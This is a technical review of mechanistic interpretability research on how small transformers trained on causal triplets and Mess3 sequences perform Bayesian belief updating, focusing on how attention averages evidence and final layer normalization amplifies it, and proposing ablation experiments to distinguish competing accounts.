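Each triplet in the data has three variables, a cause and two effects, which each take the value + or −. The cause takes either value equally often, and each effect matches it with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 in the three contexts. Each context has its own six tokens, so a token identifies the context, the variable and its value. The three tokens of a triplet appear in random order, and a delimiter separates the triplets. A sequence has 60 triplets, 20 from each context, and the network predicts the next token.

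The cause stays the same within a triplet, so its log-odds are the sum of each effect's contribution. One effect contributes $\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, two that agree contribute $2\lambda$, and two that disagree cancel out.

| Context | Log-odds after one effect | Log-odds after two that agree | Probability of the favored value after one, then two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 1.695 | 0.700, 0.845 |
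| 0.8 | 1.386 | 2.773 | 0.800, 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 4.394 | 0.900, 0.988 |

Each network has one held-out context. Whenever both effects came before the cause in that context, Mohammadpour and Franke removed the cause from the training loss and prevented later positions from attending to it. The network therefore never learned directly to predict the cause from two effects in that context, though it did in the other two contexts. In the held-out context, it learned to predict the cause from a single effect.

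They trained 45 networks, 15 for each choice of held-out context. Each network has 4,051 parameters, a 16-dimensional residual stream, two blocks with one attention head apiece, and MLPs with 16 hidden units. Layer normalization comes before every attention and MLP layer and again before the output.

### Attention keeps the direction of the evidence

Only one of the two attention layers in each network carries the relevant information. Mohammadpour and Franke identified it by running pairs of sequences and replacing an attention layer's output in one run with its output from the other. It was the first layer in 31 networks and the second in 14. That layer's attention weights depend on position, not on the tokens.

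They then examined the residual stream just after this layer, at the second token of each triplet, and fitted it as a constant plus one term for the newer token and one for the older. Almost none of the variation depended on the two tokens jointly. The same fit to a table of random vectors would leave about 57 percent of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained share in the networks was orders of magnitude smaller.

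The sizes of the two terms show whether the stream holds a sum or an average. In a sum, each token would contribute as much as it does alone, and in an average, half as much. The measured weights were between 0.54 and 0.57 in every context, so the stream holds roughly an average, as expected when attention weights must sum to one.

An average of two equal pieces of evidence is no stronger than either piece. The correct log-odds take five values, $-2\lambda$, $-\lambda$, 0, $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, but the residual stream takes only about three along the direction that represents the evidence: positive, negative and zero. Mohammadpour and Franke call this direction the belief coordinate. It shows which value of the cause the effects favor, but not how many effects support that value.

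The number of effects is still present elsewhere in the stream, because the embeddings also identify which variables have appeared. A later component could use that number to double the evidence. An MLP could do this by multiplying the two quantities, but these networks mostly use the final normalization.

### A shorter vector, divided by less

In each context, the centered embeddings contain a vector for each variable that doesn't depend on the variable's value. These three vectors are about equally long and sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus one half of the third. The stream contains one effect's variable vector at full length after the first effect, and the average of the two effects' vectors, which is about half as long, after the second. If the effects agree, the evidence along the belief coordinate keeps its strength while the rest of the vector shrinks.

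If the variable vectors made up nearly all of the length, dividing by it would double the evidence, even though the measured weights are slightly above one half. With a weight of 0.55 for each token, two agreeing effects give 1.10 times the evidence of one before normalization. The variable part shrinks to 0.55 of its length, so normalization multiplies the evidence by a further 1.82, for a total of 2. Any other content in the vector that keeps its length reduces the gain. For example, if the other content had a fixed length of 0.3 times that of one variable vector, the total would be 1.83.

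To measure the two factors in the trained networks, Mohammadpour and Franke wrote the log-odds of the cause as

$$\frac{\langle \gamma \odot (h - \mu(h)),\, w \rangle}{\sigma(h)} + \text{constant}$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the final normalization, $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are its mean and standard deviation, $\gamma$ is the learned gain, and $w$ is the difference between the output vectors for the two cause tokens. The total gain from one effect to two agreeing effects then splits into a component factor and a normalization factor:

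$$F = F_w \times F_\sigma$$

The component factor $F_w$ is the ratio of the numerators, so it includes everything that attention, the MLPs and the embeddings add along the relevant direction. The normalization factor $F_\sigma$ measures the effect of the decrease in $\sigma$. Mohammadpour and Franke computed both factors for every network and context, and the normalization factor accounted for most of the gain. Most of the decrease in $\sigma^2$ occurred in the plane of the variable vectors, as expected from the geometry.

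When two effects disagree, their evidence cancels and the belief coordinate is near zero. The vector is still shorter than after one effect, so normalization amplifies it, but the belief coordinate stays near zero. The same gain therefore works whether or not the effects agree.

### Multiplying log-odds by a count

The divisor in layer normalization reflects how much evidence there is, whereas Bayes' rule divides by the probability of that evidence. In the 0.8 context, after two effects that favor the first value of the cause, the unnormalized beliefs in its two values are $(0.32, 0.02)$. Dividing by their total, 0.34, gives $(0.941, 0.059)$. If the effects disagree, the unnormalized beliefs are $(0.08, 0.08)$ and the total is only 0.16. The divisor in layer normalization should change much less between these two cases, because it depends mainly on which variables have appeared.

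The normalization multiplies the log-odds by approximately the number of agreeing effects. In the 0.8 context, it helps raise them from 1.386 to 2.773, which squares the odds from 4 to 16. Attention could have done this itself by adding the two tokens at full strength, but it averages them. The normalization undoes the averaging and so completes the product of the likelihoods.

The output softmax divides by a total, the last step listed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). It turns log-odds of 2.773 into a probability of 0.941, which works here because each value of the cause has its own token.

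### Where the vector shrinks too little

In the held-out context, the networks matched the correct log-odds after one effect but fell short after two. The belief coordinate just after attention looked the same as in the other contexts, so the error arose later. Mohammadpour and Franke found that $\sigma^2$ fell only 67 percent as much as in the contexts with full training. The vector's length and the divisor were therefore too large, which made the network underconfident.

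To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the total gain is exactly 2 with full training and the component factor is 1.10 in every context. With 67 percent of the shrinkage, the normalization factor falls from 1.82 to 1.37 and the total gain from 2 to 1.51. In the 0.8 context, this would lower the probability of the favored cause from 0.941 to 0.890.

Mohammadpour and Franke also looked for the source of the deficit. The squared length of the sum of the components' outputs depends on the length of each output and on how closely each pair aligns. In the held-out context, the lengths were nearly the same, but the alignments differed slightly, and no single pair explained the deficit. This suggests that the network has no separate counter that it can apply to any context. The correct gain depends on many vectors partly canceling, and training adjusts that cancellation only in the cases it covers.

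The way checkpoints were chosen may inflate the held-out result. Every ten steps, Mohammadpour and Franke compared the network with the exact Bayesian predictions, averaged over contexts, and they kept the checkpoint that came closest. If that average included the held-out cases, the selection used answers that training had withheld, and the networks' partial success on those cases would overstate how well training alone generalizes. The link between insufficient shrinkage and underconfidence would still hold.

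### Adding units of belief

The measurements so far show that the belief coordinate and the vector's length vary in the right way, but not that the network uses the belief coordinate. To test whether it does, Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of the coordinate to the stream just after the working attention layer, with one unit being the amount a single effect normally supplies. They then measured the log-odds of the cause and, where only one effect had appeared, the log-odds of the other effect, its sibling.

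Each added unit shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than $\lambda$ after one effect, and by a larger amount after two. The ratio between the two shifts closely matched the ratio of the vector lengths across the 135 combinations of network and context. This is good evidence that the amplification happens after attention and applies to anything along the belief coordinate, including evidence that did not come from a token.

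The sibling provides a second check, because any change in belief about the cause should also change the prediction for the other effect. If $\Lambda_X$ and $\Lambda_Y$ are the log-odds of the cause and the sibling, Bayes' rule requires

$$\tanh(\Lambda_Y/2) = (2p-1)\tanh(\Lambda_X/2)$$

The sibling is less certain than the cause, and its probability cannot exceed $p$. The networks followed this relation across the range of interventions, with the smallest errors in the 0.9 context.

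The next table shows what the relation requires in the 0.8 context. The last column shows what would happen if the sibling's log-odds grew in proportion to the cause's.

| Log-odds of the cause | Probability of the cause | Probability of the sibling | Sibling under proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2.773 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.819 |
| 4.159 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.906 |

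The final normalization can't produce the difference between the last two columns, because it divides every logit by the same number and so leaves the ratio between the two log-odds unchanged, apart from constant terms. Under Bayes' rule, that ratio falls from 0.54 in the first row to 0.32 in the last. For small changes in belief, a linear readout followed by normalization would pass the test almost as well as exact inference. Matching exact inference at larger changes requires another nonlinear component, most likely an MLP.

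Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the belief coordinate acts as a Bayesian latent variable, because changing it changes both predictions consistently. They acknowledge that the experiment can't determine the exact causal role of the variable they call the cause. For example, the same data could come from a chain in which one effect influenced the cause, which then influenced the other effect. So the network may have learned the correct joint probabilities without representing which variable causes which.

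### What the MLP layers contribute

The appendices divide the increase in the log-odds among the components that write to the residual stream. The working attention layer contributes the most, followed by the token embeddings. In the 14 networks where the working layer is the second attention layer, the first MLP contributes almost nothing.

Position aside, the newest token has the same embedding whether it is the first or the second effect in its triplet, so the embedding's contribution can grow only because the divisor falls. Attention's share is large for a similar reason, because attention averages the evidence and the final normalization then magnifies the result.

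The MLPs may still matter more than these shares suggest. Their outputs help determine the length of the final vector, and in the 31 networks that rely on their first attention layer, much of the held-out deficit came from how the MLP outputs aligned with other components. The component and normalization factors also aren't fully separate. Each MLP reads a normalized copy of the stream, so an MLP that follows the attention layer a network relies on receives evidence that this earlier normalization has already amplified. Any resulting increase in the MLP's output counts toward the component factor.

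Predicting the second effect from the cause and the first effect requires more than a change of scale. Once the cause has appeared, the first effect gives no further information about the second. In the 0.8 context, if the cause is +, the log-odds of the second effect should be 1.386 whatever the first effect was. But when the first effect appears alone, it should shift those log-odds by 0.754. The stream after attention is additive, so this contribution remains when the cause is also present.

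At their single-token strengths, the two contributions total 2.140 if the cause and the first effect agree and 0.632 if they disagree. For normalization alone to make these totals equal, the vector would have to be 3.4 times as long when they agree. This is implausible because most of the variation in the embeddings identifies the variable, not its value. If the networks get this prediction right, the MLPs probably remove the first effect's contribution. So even here, normalization seems to handle accumulating evidence about the cause but not every step of the inference.

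### Why two effects are a special case

The geometry gives the right count partly because each triplet has only three variables. Suppose instead that a cause had ten effects, and that the eleven variable vectors were equally long, evenly spread and still summed to zero. If those vectors made up nearly all of the length, averaging $n$ of them and normalizing would multiply agreeing evidence by $\sqrt{10n/(11-n)}$.

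| Agreeing effects | Correct multiplier | Multiplier from normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.89 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Apart from the starting point, the multiplier is correct only when every variable except the cause has appeared. With two effects, that is the only case where evidence has to accumulate. Training might produce a better arrangement for ten effects, but we can't tell from the networks with two effects.

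With many unrelated tokens, the length of an average falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so normalization multiplies the evidence by about $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, and a hundred agreeing tokens would count as ten. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found this decline in a full-size language model. They fed random tokens to Llama-3.2-1B without position information and measured the standard deviation of one entry of the first layer's attention output across sequences. It fell approximately as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it also fell for ordinary sentences.

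Li and colleagues also tested whether normalization could compensate. They trained one-layer networks on inputs of up to 16 tokens and applied layer normalization directly to the attention output. On a lookup task with 4,096 tokens, this raised accuracy from 38.7 to 44.1 percent. The improvement was consistent but only partial because individual entries still varied less on longer inputs.

Normalization can also amplify the evidence only so far, because the evidence is part of the vector whose length sets the divisor. Suppose the evidence from one token is 0.2 times as long as the rest of the vector, and the rest shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The multiplier is then 2.7 after ten agreeing tokens and 4.6 after 100, and never exceeds 5.1. Once everything else has averaged away, normalization preserves little more than the sign of the evidence. A long sequence in which 60 percent of the tokens favor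 a hypothesis would then produce almost the same confidence as one in which all of them do.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) shows a related limit in hand-built networks that solve two string-classification tasks exactly, but whose output signal fades as the input gets longer. Layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ makes the loss independent of length, but with a positive $\varepsilon$ the loss still grows. Normalization only has to restore the signal to a constant strength in these tasks, whereas Bayesian evidence about a fixed cause has to get stronger with every agreeing token.

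Evidence is harder to count when tokens repeat. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that attention without position information or a causal mask represents 10 and 1100 identically, and normalization can't recover a count from identical vectors. The triplets avoid this problem because their two effects always have different tokens, even when they carry the same evidence. On Mess3, a run of 0s repeats a single token, so normalization could help only if the vectors also varied with position.

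A fixed boundary token would preserve the count, as in the model that Shaffy and colleagues study, but longer sequences would need larger parameters. They prove that, for a single attention layer that must recover every count up to $L$ after rounding, the largest parameter vector must grow as $L^{3/4}$ if the normalization has a learned gain, and as $L^{3/2}$ if it doesn't. Belief updating can often tolerate larger errors. After ten agreeing effects in the 0.8 context, the correct log-odds are 13.9, and a 10 percent error changes the probability by less than 0.00001. Precision matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a small difference between two large counts can then decide the prediction.

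Normalizing an average of unrelated tokens could also help explain the slow growth of evidence that Bigelow and colleagues fitted as $N^{1-c}$ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It would give a $c$ near 0.5, at least until the evidence made up most of the average's length. But a model that treats its examples as partly redundant could produce the same curve, so the curve alone only weakly supports this mechanism.

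For an HMM, a multiplier that levels off could even help. In the worked example, a long run of 0s gives only twice the log-odds of a single 0. A network could approximate that ceiling with a limited gain from normalization, provided something other than the repeated token made the vector shrink. This can't be tested with the triplets, because their cause never changes while the evidence arrives.

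## Ablations that would tell the accounts apart

Mohammadpour and Franke used arithmetic on recorded activations to attribute most of the gain in confidence to the final normalization, but this doesn't show what their networks would predict if the divisor were held fixed. Probes and PCA plots similarly show where a belief becomes readable but not which nonlinear step produced it. To decide between the accounts, researchers have to change one component at a time and compare the results with predictions made beforehand.

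### What each account predicts

The predictions below are for a one-layer network with layer normalization, trained on Mess3. "The gap" is the difference in loss between the exact predictor and the best network that can only sum one term per token before the output softmax. A network that performs the whole belief update closes the gap.

| Intervention | MLP account | Attention account | Layer-normalization account | Output-softmax account |
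|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without an MLP | gap opens | gap stays closed | gap stays closed | gap is open before and after |
| Retrain with a linear MLP | gap opens | gap stays closed | gap stays closed | gap is open before and after |
| Retrain with a gated MLP | gap closes with fewer hidden units | no change | no change | no change |
| Fix attention weights to their average by distance | gap stays closed | gap opens | gap stays closed | no change |
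| Hold the divisor constant at test time | gap stays closed | gap stays closed | gap opens | no change |
| Hold the divisor constant in training | gap stays closed | gap stays closed | gap opens | no change |
| Double the belief part of the stream before the final normalization | log-odds nearly double | log-odds nearly double | no change if the stream holds an unnormalized belief | log-odds nearly double |
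| Add a belief vector after attention | linear in probability, then levels off | linear in probability | linear in log-odds, steeper where the vector is short | linear in log-odds, with one slope |

The last column needs no ablation. If nothing inside the network does more than add, the unmodified network should already show the gap, so a loss close to the exact one would refute the account for that network.

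A linear MLP keeps the layer's parameters and any linear work it did, and removes only the nonlinearity. If a network without an MLP does worse than one with a linear MLP, the difference comes from those parameters or that linear work, not from the nonlinear steps of Bayes' rule. A gated MLP tests whether the layer multiplies beliefs by evidence. Gated units form exact products, so if the layer does multiply them, a gated version should need fewer units than a GELU version to reach the same loss. If the layer has instead learned a smooth approximation to the updated belief, gating should help less.

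Doubling the whole stream before a normalization would be uninformative, because the normalization removes any shared scale. Doubling only the belief part would mainly separate two versions of the layer-normalization account. An unnormalized belief that dominates the vector would come out of the normalization unchanged. The averaged evidence that Mohammadpour and Franke describe is a small part of its vector, so doubling it would nearly double the log-odds, as in the other columns.

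If the divisor is held fixed, the network's predictions depend on which constant is used. In the triplet networks, suppose that a second agreeing effect multiplies the evidence by 1.10 before the final normalization and shrinks the vector to 0.55 of its length. With the divisor fixed at the one-effect length, the network in the 0.8 context would give the cause a probability of 0.82 after two effects instead of 0.94. With the divisor fixed at the average of the two lengths, it would give 0.86 after one effect and 0.88 after two, where the correct values are 0.80 and 0.94. Either result would support the layer-normalization account, but only the one-effect length leaves the prediction after one effect unchanged.

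### How much loss is at stake on Mess3

In a one-layer network with no MLP, no normalization and attention weights that depend only on position, each logit is a sum of one term per token. Mess3 is symmetric in its three tokens, so the best network of this kind needs only one number per position, the amount by which a token there raises its own logit. Fitting those numbers gives the lowest loss that additive logits can reach.

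The next table compares that minimum with the exact loss and with the losses of two stricter readouts. The first readout treats the additive estimate that Piotrowski and colleagues describe as the belief. The second makes the logits a fitted multiple of that estimate, which keeps its rate of decay while the output softmax applies the exponential. The last three columns give the excess over the exact predictor's loss, in nats, averaged over all contexts of the given length.

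| Setting | Tokens seen | Exact loss | Estimate used as the belief | Logits linear in the estimate | Best additive logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.6$, $x = 0.15$ | 2 | 1.0894 | 0.00015 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$, $x = 0.15$ | 3 | 1.0890 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| $\alpha = 0.85$, $x = 0.05$ | 2 | 0.8134 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| $\alpha = 0.85$, $x = 0.05$ | 3 | 0.7981 | not a valid probability | 0.012 | 0.005 |

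In the worked example's setting, the loss gap between additive logits and exact predictions is too small to tell the accounts apart. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 1.0986 nats. Learning from three tokens can lower that by at most 0.0096 nats, and additive logits achieve more than 99 percent of this reduction. An ordinary comparison of losses would therefore not detect that a network had been retrained there without its MLP. Even the networks that Agarwal and colleagues trained, which were accurate by most standards, missed the exact predictions by about 0.0001 nats, which is more than the whole gap at three tokens.

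The setting that Shai and colleagues used is much better for this purpose. The gap at three tokens is about 0.005 nats there, about 50 times that training error. The additive formula isn't supported as a description of attention at this setting, but the minimum in the last column doesn't rely on it, because the fit allows any weights. The gap also grows quickly with length, and a short program could compute it for all 59,049 sequences of ten tokens. The program can weight every context by its exact probability, so the measured loss varies only between training runs and has no sampling error.

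More than a third of the three-token gap comes from contexts like 0, 1, 0, where a different token separates two matching ones. After 0, 1, 0, the exact probability that the next token is 0 is 0.68, but the best additive logits give about 0.59. After 0, 1, 2, the additive logits are almost perfect. The responsible component must therefore make most of its difference in contexts like 0, 1, 0, so comparing losses for each context is a sharper test than comparing average losses.

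### What a change of gain can and cannot recover

The final normalization multiplies all the log-odds in a context by one number, so it can make an additive prediction more or less confident but can't change the ratio between two log-odds. This scaling is enough for exact prediction with two tokens, but not with three.

To see why, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the weights of the oldest, middle and newest token. After 0, 0, 1, the log-odds of tokens 0 and 1 against token 2 are in the ratio $(u+v)/w$, whatever the gain. At $\alpha = 0.85$ the exact ratio is 1.17. After 0, 1, 0 the ratio is $(u+w)/v$ and its exact value is 4.05. Matching both exact ratios requires $u = 0.74w$ and $v = 0.43w$. The ratio after 0, 1, 1 would then be $u/(v+w) = 0.52$, but the exact ratio is 0.10.

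Even if normalization applied the ideal gain in every context, about 0.0015 of the 0.005-nat gap would remain, at least for weights that treat the three tokens alike. So on Mess3, layer normalization can account for at most about 70 percent of the gap at this length. If a network with fixed attention and no MLP had a gap below 0.0015 nats, that would point to a mistake in the experiment.

These limits suggest training eight networks instead of two, one for each combination of a nonlinear or linear MLP, free or fixed attention weights, and a free or constant divisor. The network with all three restrictions can't get below 0.005 nats after three tokens, so a lower value would indicate an error in the set-up. The network with only a free divisor should reach between 0.0015 and 0.005 nats. The network with only a nonlinear MLP can close the gap if the layer is wide enough. The arithmetic above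 sets no limit for the network with only free attention weights, because it assumes that each term depends on one token, and a free weight can depend on several.

Retraining shows what a component can do, which may differ from what it does when the others are available. If the MLP and attention can each close the gap alone, only interventions on the unrestricted network can show which of them it uses. Training would also have to be repeated from many random seeds, because Mohammadpour and Franke's networks had identical architectures but did not all rely on the same attention layer.

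### Contexts that share a belief

Another kind of test leaves the network intact and compares different contexts that lead to the same belief. In Chedid's example, two equally probable hypotheses produce the letter A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so any sequence with one more A than B gives the same posterior.

| Sequence | Posterior of the first hypothesis | Probability of the sequence | Share of A's |
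|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| AAB | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| AAABB | 0.8 | 0.0128 | 0.60 |

The correct next-letter prediction is the same in all three cases. An unnormalized belief would differ in size by a factor of 39 between the first row and the last, and an attention average would follow the last column. If the activations first agree along the directions that determine the prediction after the MLP, then the MLP removed the difference, and if they first agree there after a normalization, the division removed it.

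In a one-layer network, everything after attention works on a single position, so swapping the whole vector there between these sequences would only swap their predictions, which are the same. Swapping only the divisor is more useful. AAABB with the divisor from A will give the wrong confidence if the length of the vector carries the amount of evidence, and almost the same prediction as before if the length carries nothing relevant.

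Mess3 has few exact ties of this kind, but a small change to the process creates arbitrarily many. At each step, the modified process pauses with probability 0.2, keeping its state and emitting a fourth, blank token. A blank carries no information about the state, so the sequences (0, 0) and (0, blank, 0) both lead to the belief $(0.735, 0.133, 0.133)$. Inserting the blank lowers the sequence's probability from 0.084 to 0.017. The drawback is that attention can no longer discount tokens by distance alone, because a blank takes up a position but the state cannot change during it. The network would need weights that respond to blanks, and could then divide the computation differently than it does on ordinary Mess3.

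In the worked example's setting, ordinary Mess3 has one pair of contexts that isolates the additive step: a long run of 0s followed by a 1, and a long run of 1s followed by a 0. Their beliefs and probabilities are equal, but their additive estimates differ. Whatever makes the representations of these two contexts more similar is therefore correcting the additive estimate rather than dividing by the probability of the sequence. The pair can't be used for this test at $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, because the two beliefs differ there.

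### Adding a belief and reading the response

Adding a belief vector after attention tests the coordinates as well as the component, but only if the vector is large. At $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, a single token 0 raises the probability that the next token is 0 from 0.333 to 0.674. A vector with half that effect gives about 0.504 whether the response is linear in probability or in log-odds.

With twice the effect of one token, a response that is linear in log-odds gives 0.895, while one that is linear in probability would exceed 1, so it has to level off somewhere. If the network treats the added vector as belief in state 0, the response should level off at 0.7725, because even an observer who is certain of the state can't predict the next token better than that. A network that exceeds 0.7725 is adding to its logits and has no later step that converts a belief into a prediction.

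In Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, predictions for the other effect stayed below a ceiling of this kind while the log-odds of the cause kept rising. On Mess3, an experimenter would see only the flattened response, because no token represents a hidden state.

### Why removing a component misleads

The simplest ablation deletes a component's output from a trained network and measures the damage, but later layers often compensate for part of it. To measure this compensation, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares how much an attention head directly adds to the correct next token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

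They found such self-repair in many late heads across several families of language models, on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes left the prediction better than before the ablation. Part of it came from a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote and stop doing so when there is less to erase. This could matter for the mapping network of Agarwal and colleagues, in which many later heads seemed partly redundant when removed one at a time, because such heads may still contribute to the computation when they are present.

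A one-layer network has no later layers, but it doesn't escape the problem, because the final normalization also compensates. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to it. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

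where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and every remaining logit grows. For a logit of 15 and a lost contribution of 0.5, a ratio of 1.02 gives a net change of −0.21. A ratio of 1.05 gives +0.23, and the network becomes more confident in the right answer after losing a component that supported it.

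On Mess3 this side effect could be larger than the effect under study. Suppose that deleting the MLP's output shortens the final vector by 20 percent and does nothing else. All log-odds then grow by 25 percent. After three 0s at $\alpha = 0.85$, the probability of another 0 rises from 0.765 to 0.838, which raises the loss in that context by 0.018 nats, more than three times the average gap. An experimenter who saw only the rise in loss would wrongly conclude that the MLP had been renormalizing the belief.

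The remedy is to run each ablation twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* does this for single neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount in both runs. For six neurons that seemed to control confidence, it changed much less with the divisor frozen, so most of their effect had passed through the normalization.

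### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

An ablation has to replace the output it removes with another value. Zero is often the least natural choice, because the rest of the network has never received an input without that component's usual constant part. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant part and removes the variation. Resampling uses the component's output from another context, which is realistic on its own but may not fit the context where it is inserted.

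Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of ablation on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the tokens for which the head mattered most. The normalization divisor shrank for 100 percent of those tokens under zero replacement, 98.75 percent under mean replacement and 90.66 percent under resampling. In another head, zero replacement sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

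On Mess3, replacing the MLP's output with its mean has the same effect within the belief triangle as replacing it with zero. Averaged over contexts, the exact belief and the additive estimate both equal the uniform distribution, so the MLP's correction between them averages zero. The two replacements differ only in their effect on whatever else the MLP writes, and the largest component of variation after the MLP in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks probably lies outside the triangle. Mean replacement is preferable because it preserves the constant part of that other output.

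Resampling does more harm because it inserts a correction from an unrelated sequence. After a long run of 0s at $\alpha = 0.6$, the additive estimate is $(0.926, 0.037, 0.037)$. Adding the correction from a long run of 1s gives $(0.980, -0.071, 0.091)$, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate and isn't a probability distribution. On average, an unrelated correction produces twice the squared error of no correction, so it should roughly double the rise in loss. Two studies of the same layer could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of two if they used different replacements.

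X's experiments show how far an average can be from a natural activation. Besides swapping activations between sequences, he replaced the activation at one position with the center of the cluster assigned to a chosen hidden state. He then compared the model's prediction with the one that would be correct if that state were certain. At the easy level, the divergence between the two was 0.785 without the replacement, 0.323 with the right center and 0.938 with a wrong one. At the medium level, the values were 0.385, 0.188 and 0.394. The right center reduced the divergence, but much of it remained. This may be because a center averages over many contexts in which the state was uncertain, so it represents a typical belief in that cluster rather than certainty.

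Closely matched donors avoid most of these difficulties. To find the working attention layer, Mohammadpour and Franke took the replacement from a sequence whose last triplet matched the original on every token except the newest. Replacing only what the residual connection carried reproduced 47 percent of the difference between the two sequences' logits, and the working attention layer accounted for the rest. The two shares add up to the full difference, which suggests that nothing later compensated for either replacement.

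### Language models without normalization

Holding the divisor constant is the most direct test of the layer-normalization account. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Because doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, they changed one normalization at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, beginning with those before the MLPs and ending with the one before the output.

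The finished models performed slightly worse than the best ordinary versions. On a filtered set of text, their loss was higher by 0.086 nats for the smallest model, 0.096 and 0.081 for the middle two, and 0.025 for the largest. Longer training didn't close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalization can't play a substantial role in language modeling.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to belief updating. The remaining losses are between 5 and 18 times the entire three-token gap on Mess3, so a model could lose its normal way of renormalizing beliefs and still count as nearly unharmed. The models could also have learned another method during the extra training. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that pushed vectors at different positions toward the same length. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the version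 without normalization it stayed between about 300 and 500. A fixed divisor does less damage when the lengths hardly vary, and a network that used length to encode the amount of evidence would have had to encode it another way.

GPT-2 Medium did become more confident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) In the largest model, overconfidence caused very large losses on a few sequences. Its average loss on the unfiltered text was 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. An experimenter who repeats this on an HMM should look at individual contexts, since a missing division may do little harm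 in most of them and a great deal in the rest.

The neurons that control confidence connect this result to the MLP account. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, they have large output weights but write almost entirely into directions that the final map to logits ignores. Their output lengthens the residual vector, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The most probable token usually stays the same but gets a lower probability. The paper reports such neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and finds that they reduce confidence when a model continues a repeated passage. In Baroni and colleagues' normalization-free version of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest of these neurons with their means no longer affected the loss.

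A layer could renormalize beliefs in the same way, by writing the total of an unnormalized belief into an unused direction and leaving the division to the normalization. Nobody has shown that these neurons compute the total in Bayes' rule, and a general tendency to hedge would produce the same measurements. But their existence shows that training can split the setting of confidence between an MLP and a normalization. In a network that renormalized beliefs this way, removing either the MLP or the normalization would open the gap, so the first and third columns of the prediction table would both seem right. Freezing the divisor while replacing the MLP's output would reveal that the MLP acts through the normalization, because its effect would then mostly disappear.

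The experiment is cleaner in small networks, which can be trained without normalization from the start. Baroni and colleagues cite earlier work that trained toy language models this way, but doubt that it would work for large ones. They also discuss Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalization proposed in 2025, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry separately, where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant unrelated to the one in Mess3. Dynamic Tanh removes the shared divisor but adds a new nonlinearity, so a constant divisor is the better substitute here.

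### Tests already run in part

The belief-vector test has the most complete result so far. In the triplet networks, the response of the cause was linear in log-odds and steeper where the vector was shorter, which matches the prediction in the layer-normalization column. But the hidden cause in those sequences never changes, so the result doesn't show how a network handles spreading.

Fixing the attention weights on Mess3 would be a mild intervention, because the weights Piotrowski and colleagues measured already hardly depend on the tokens. Gibson, Cui and Reddy imposed a stricter constraint on Markov chains by forcing one attention layer to use equal weights, and all four strategies still appeared in wide enough networks. Agarwal and colleagues also retrained a network under a restriction in their late-attention experiment, but they left attention in seven of its nine layers.

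The evidence on MLPs is the least direct. Agarwal and colleagues removed whole layers, attention and MLP together. Piotrowski and colleagues varied the number of heads and layers but not the MLP. Their networks would be a natural place to start because each trained on only about 15 million tokens, so ten seeds for each of the eight combinations would take about 1.2 billion tokens.
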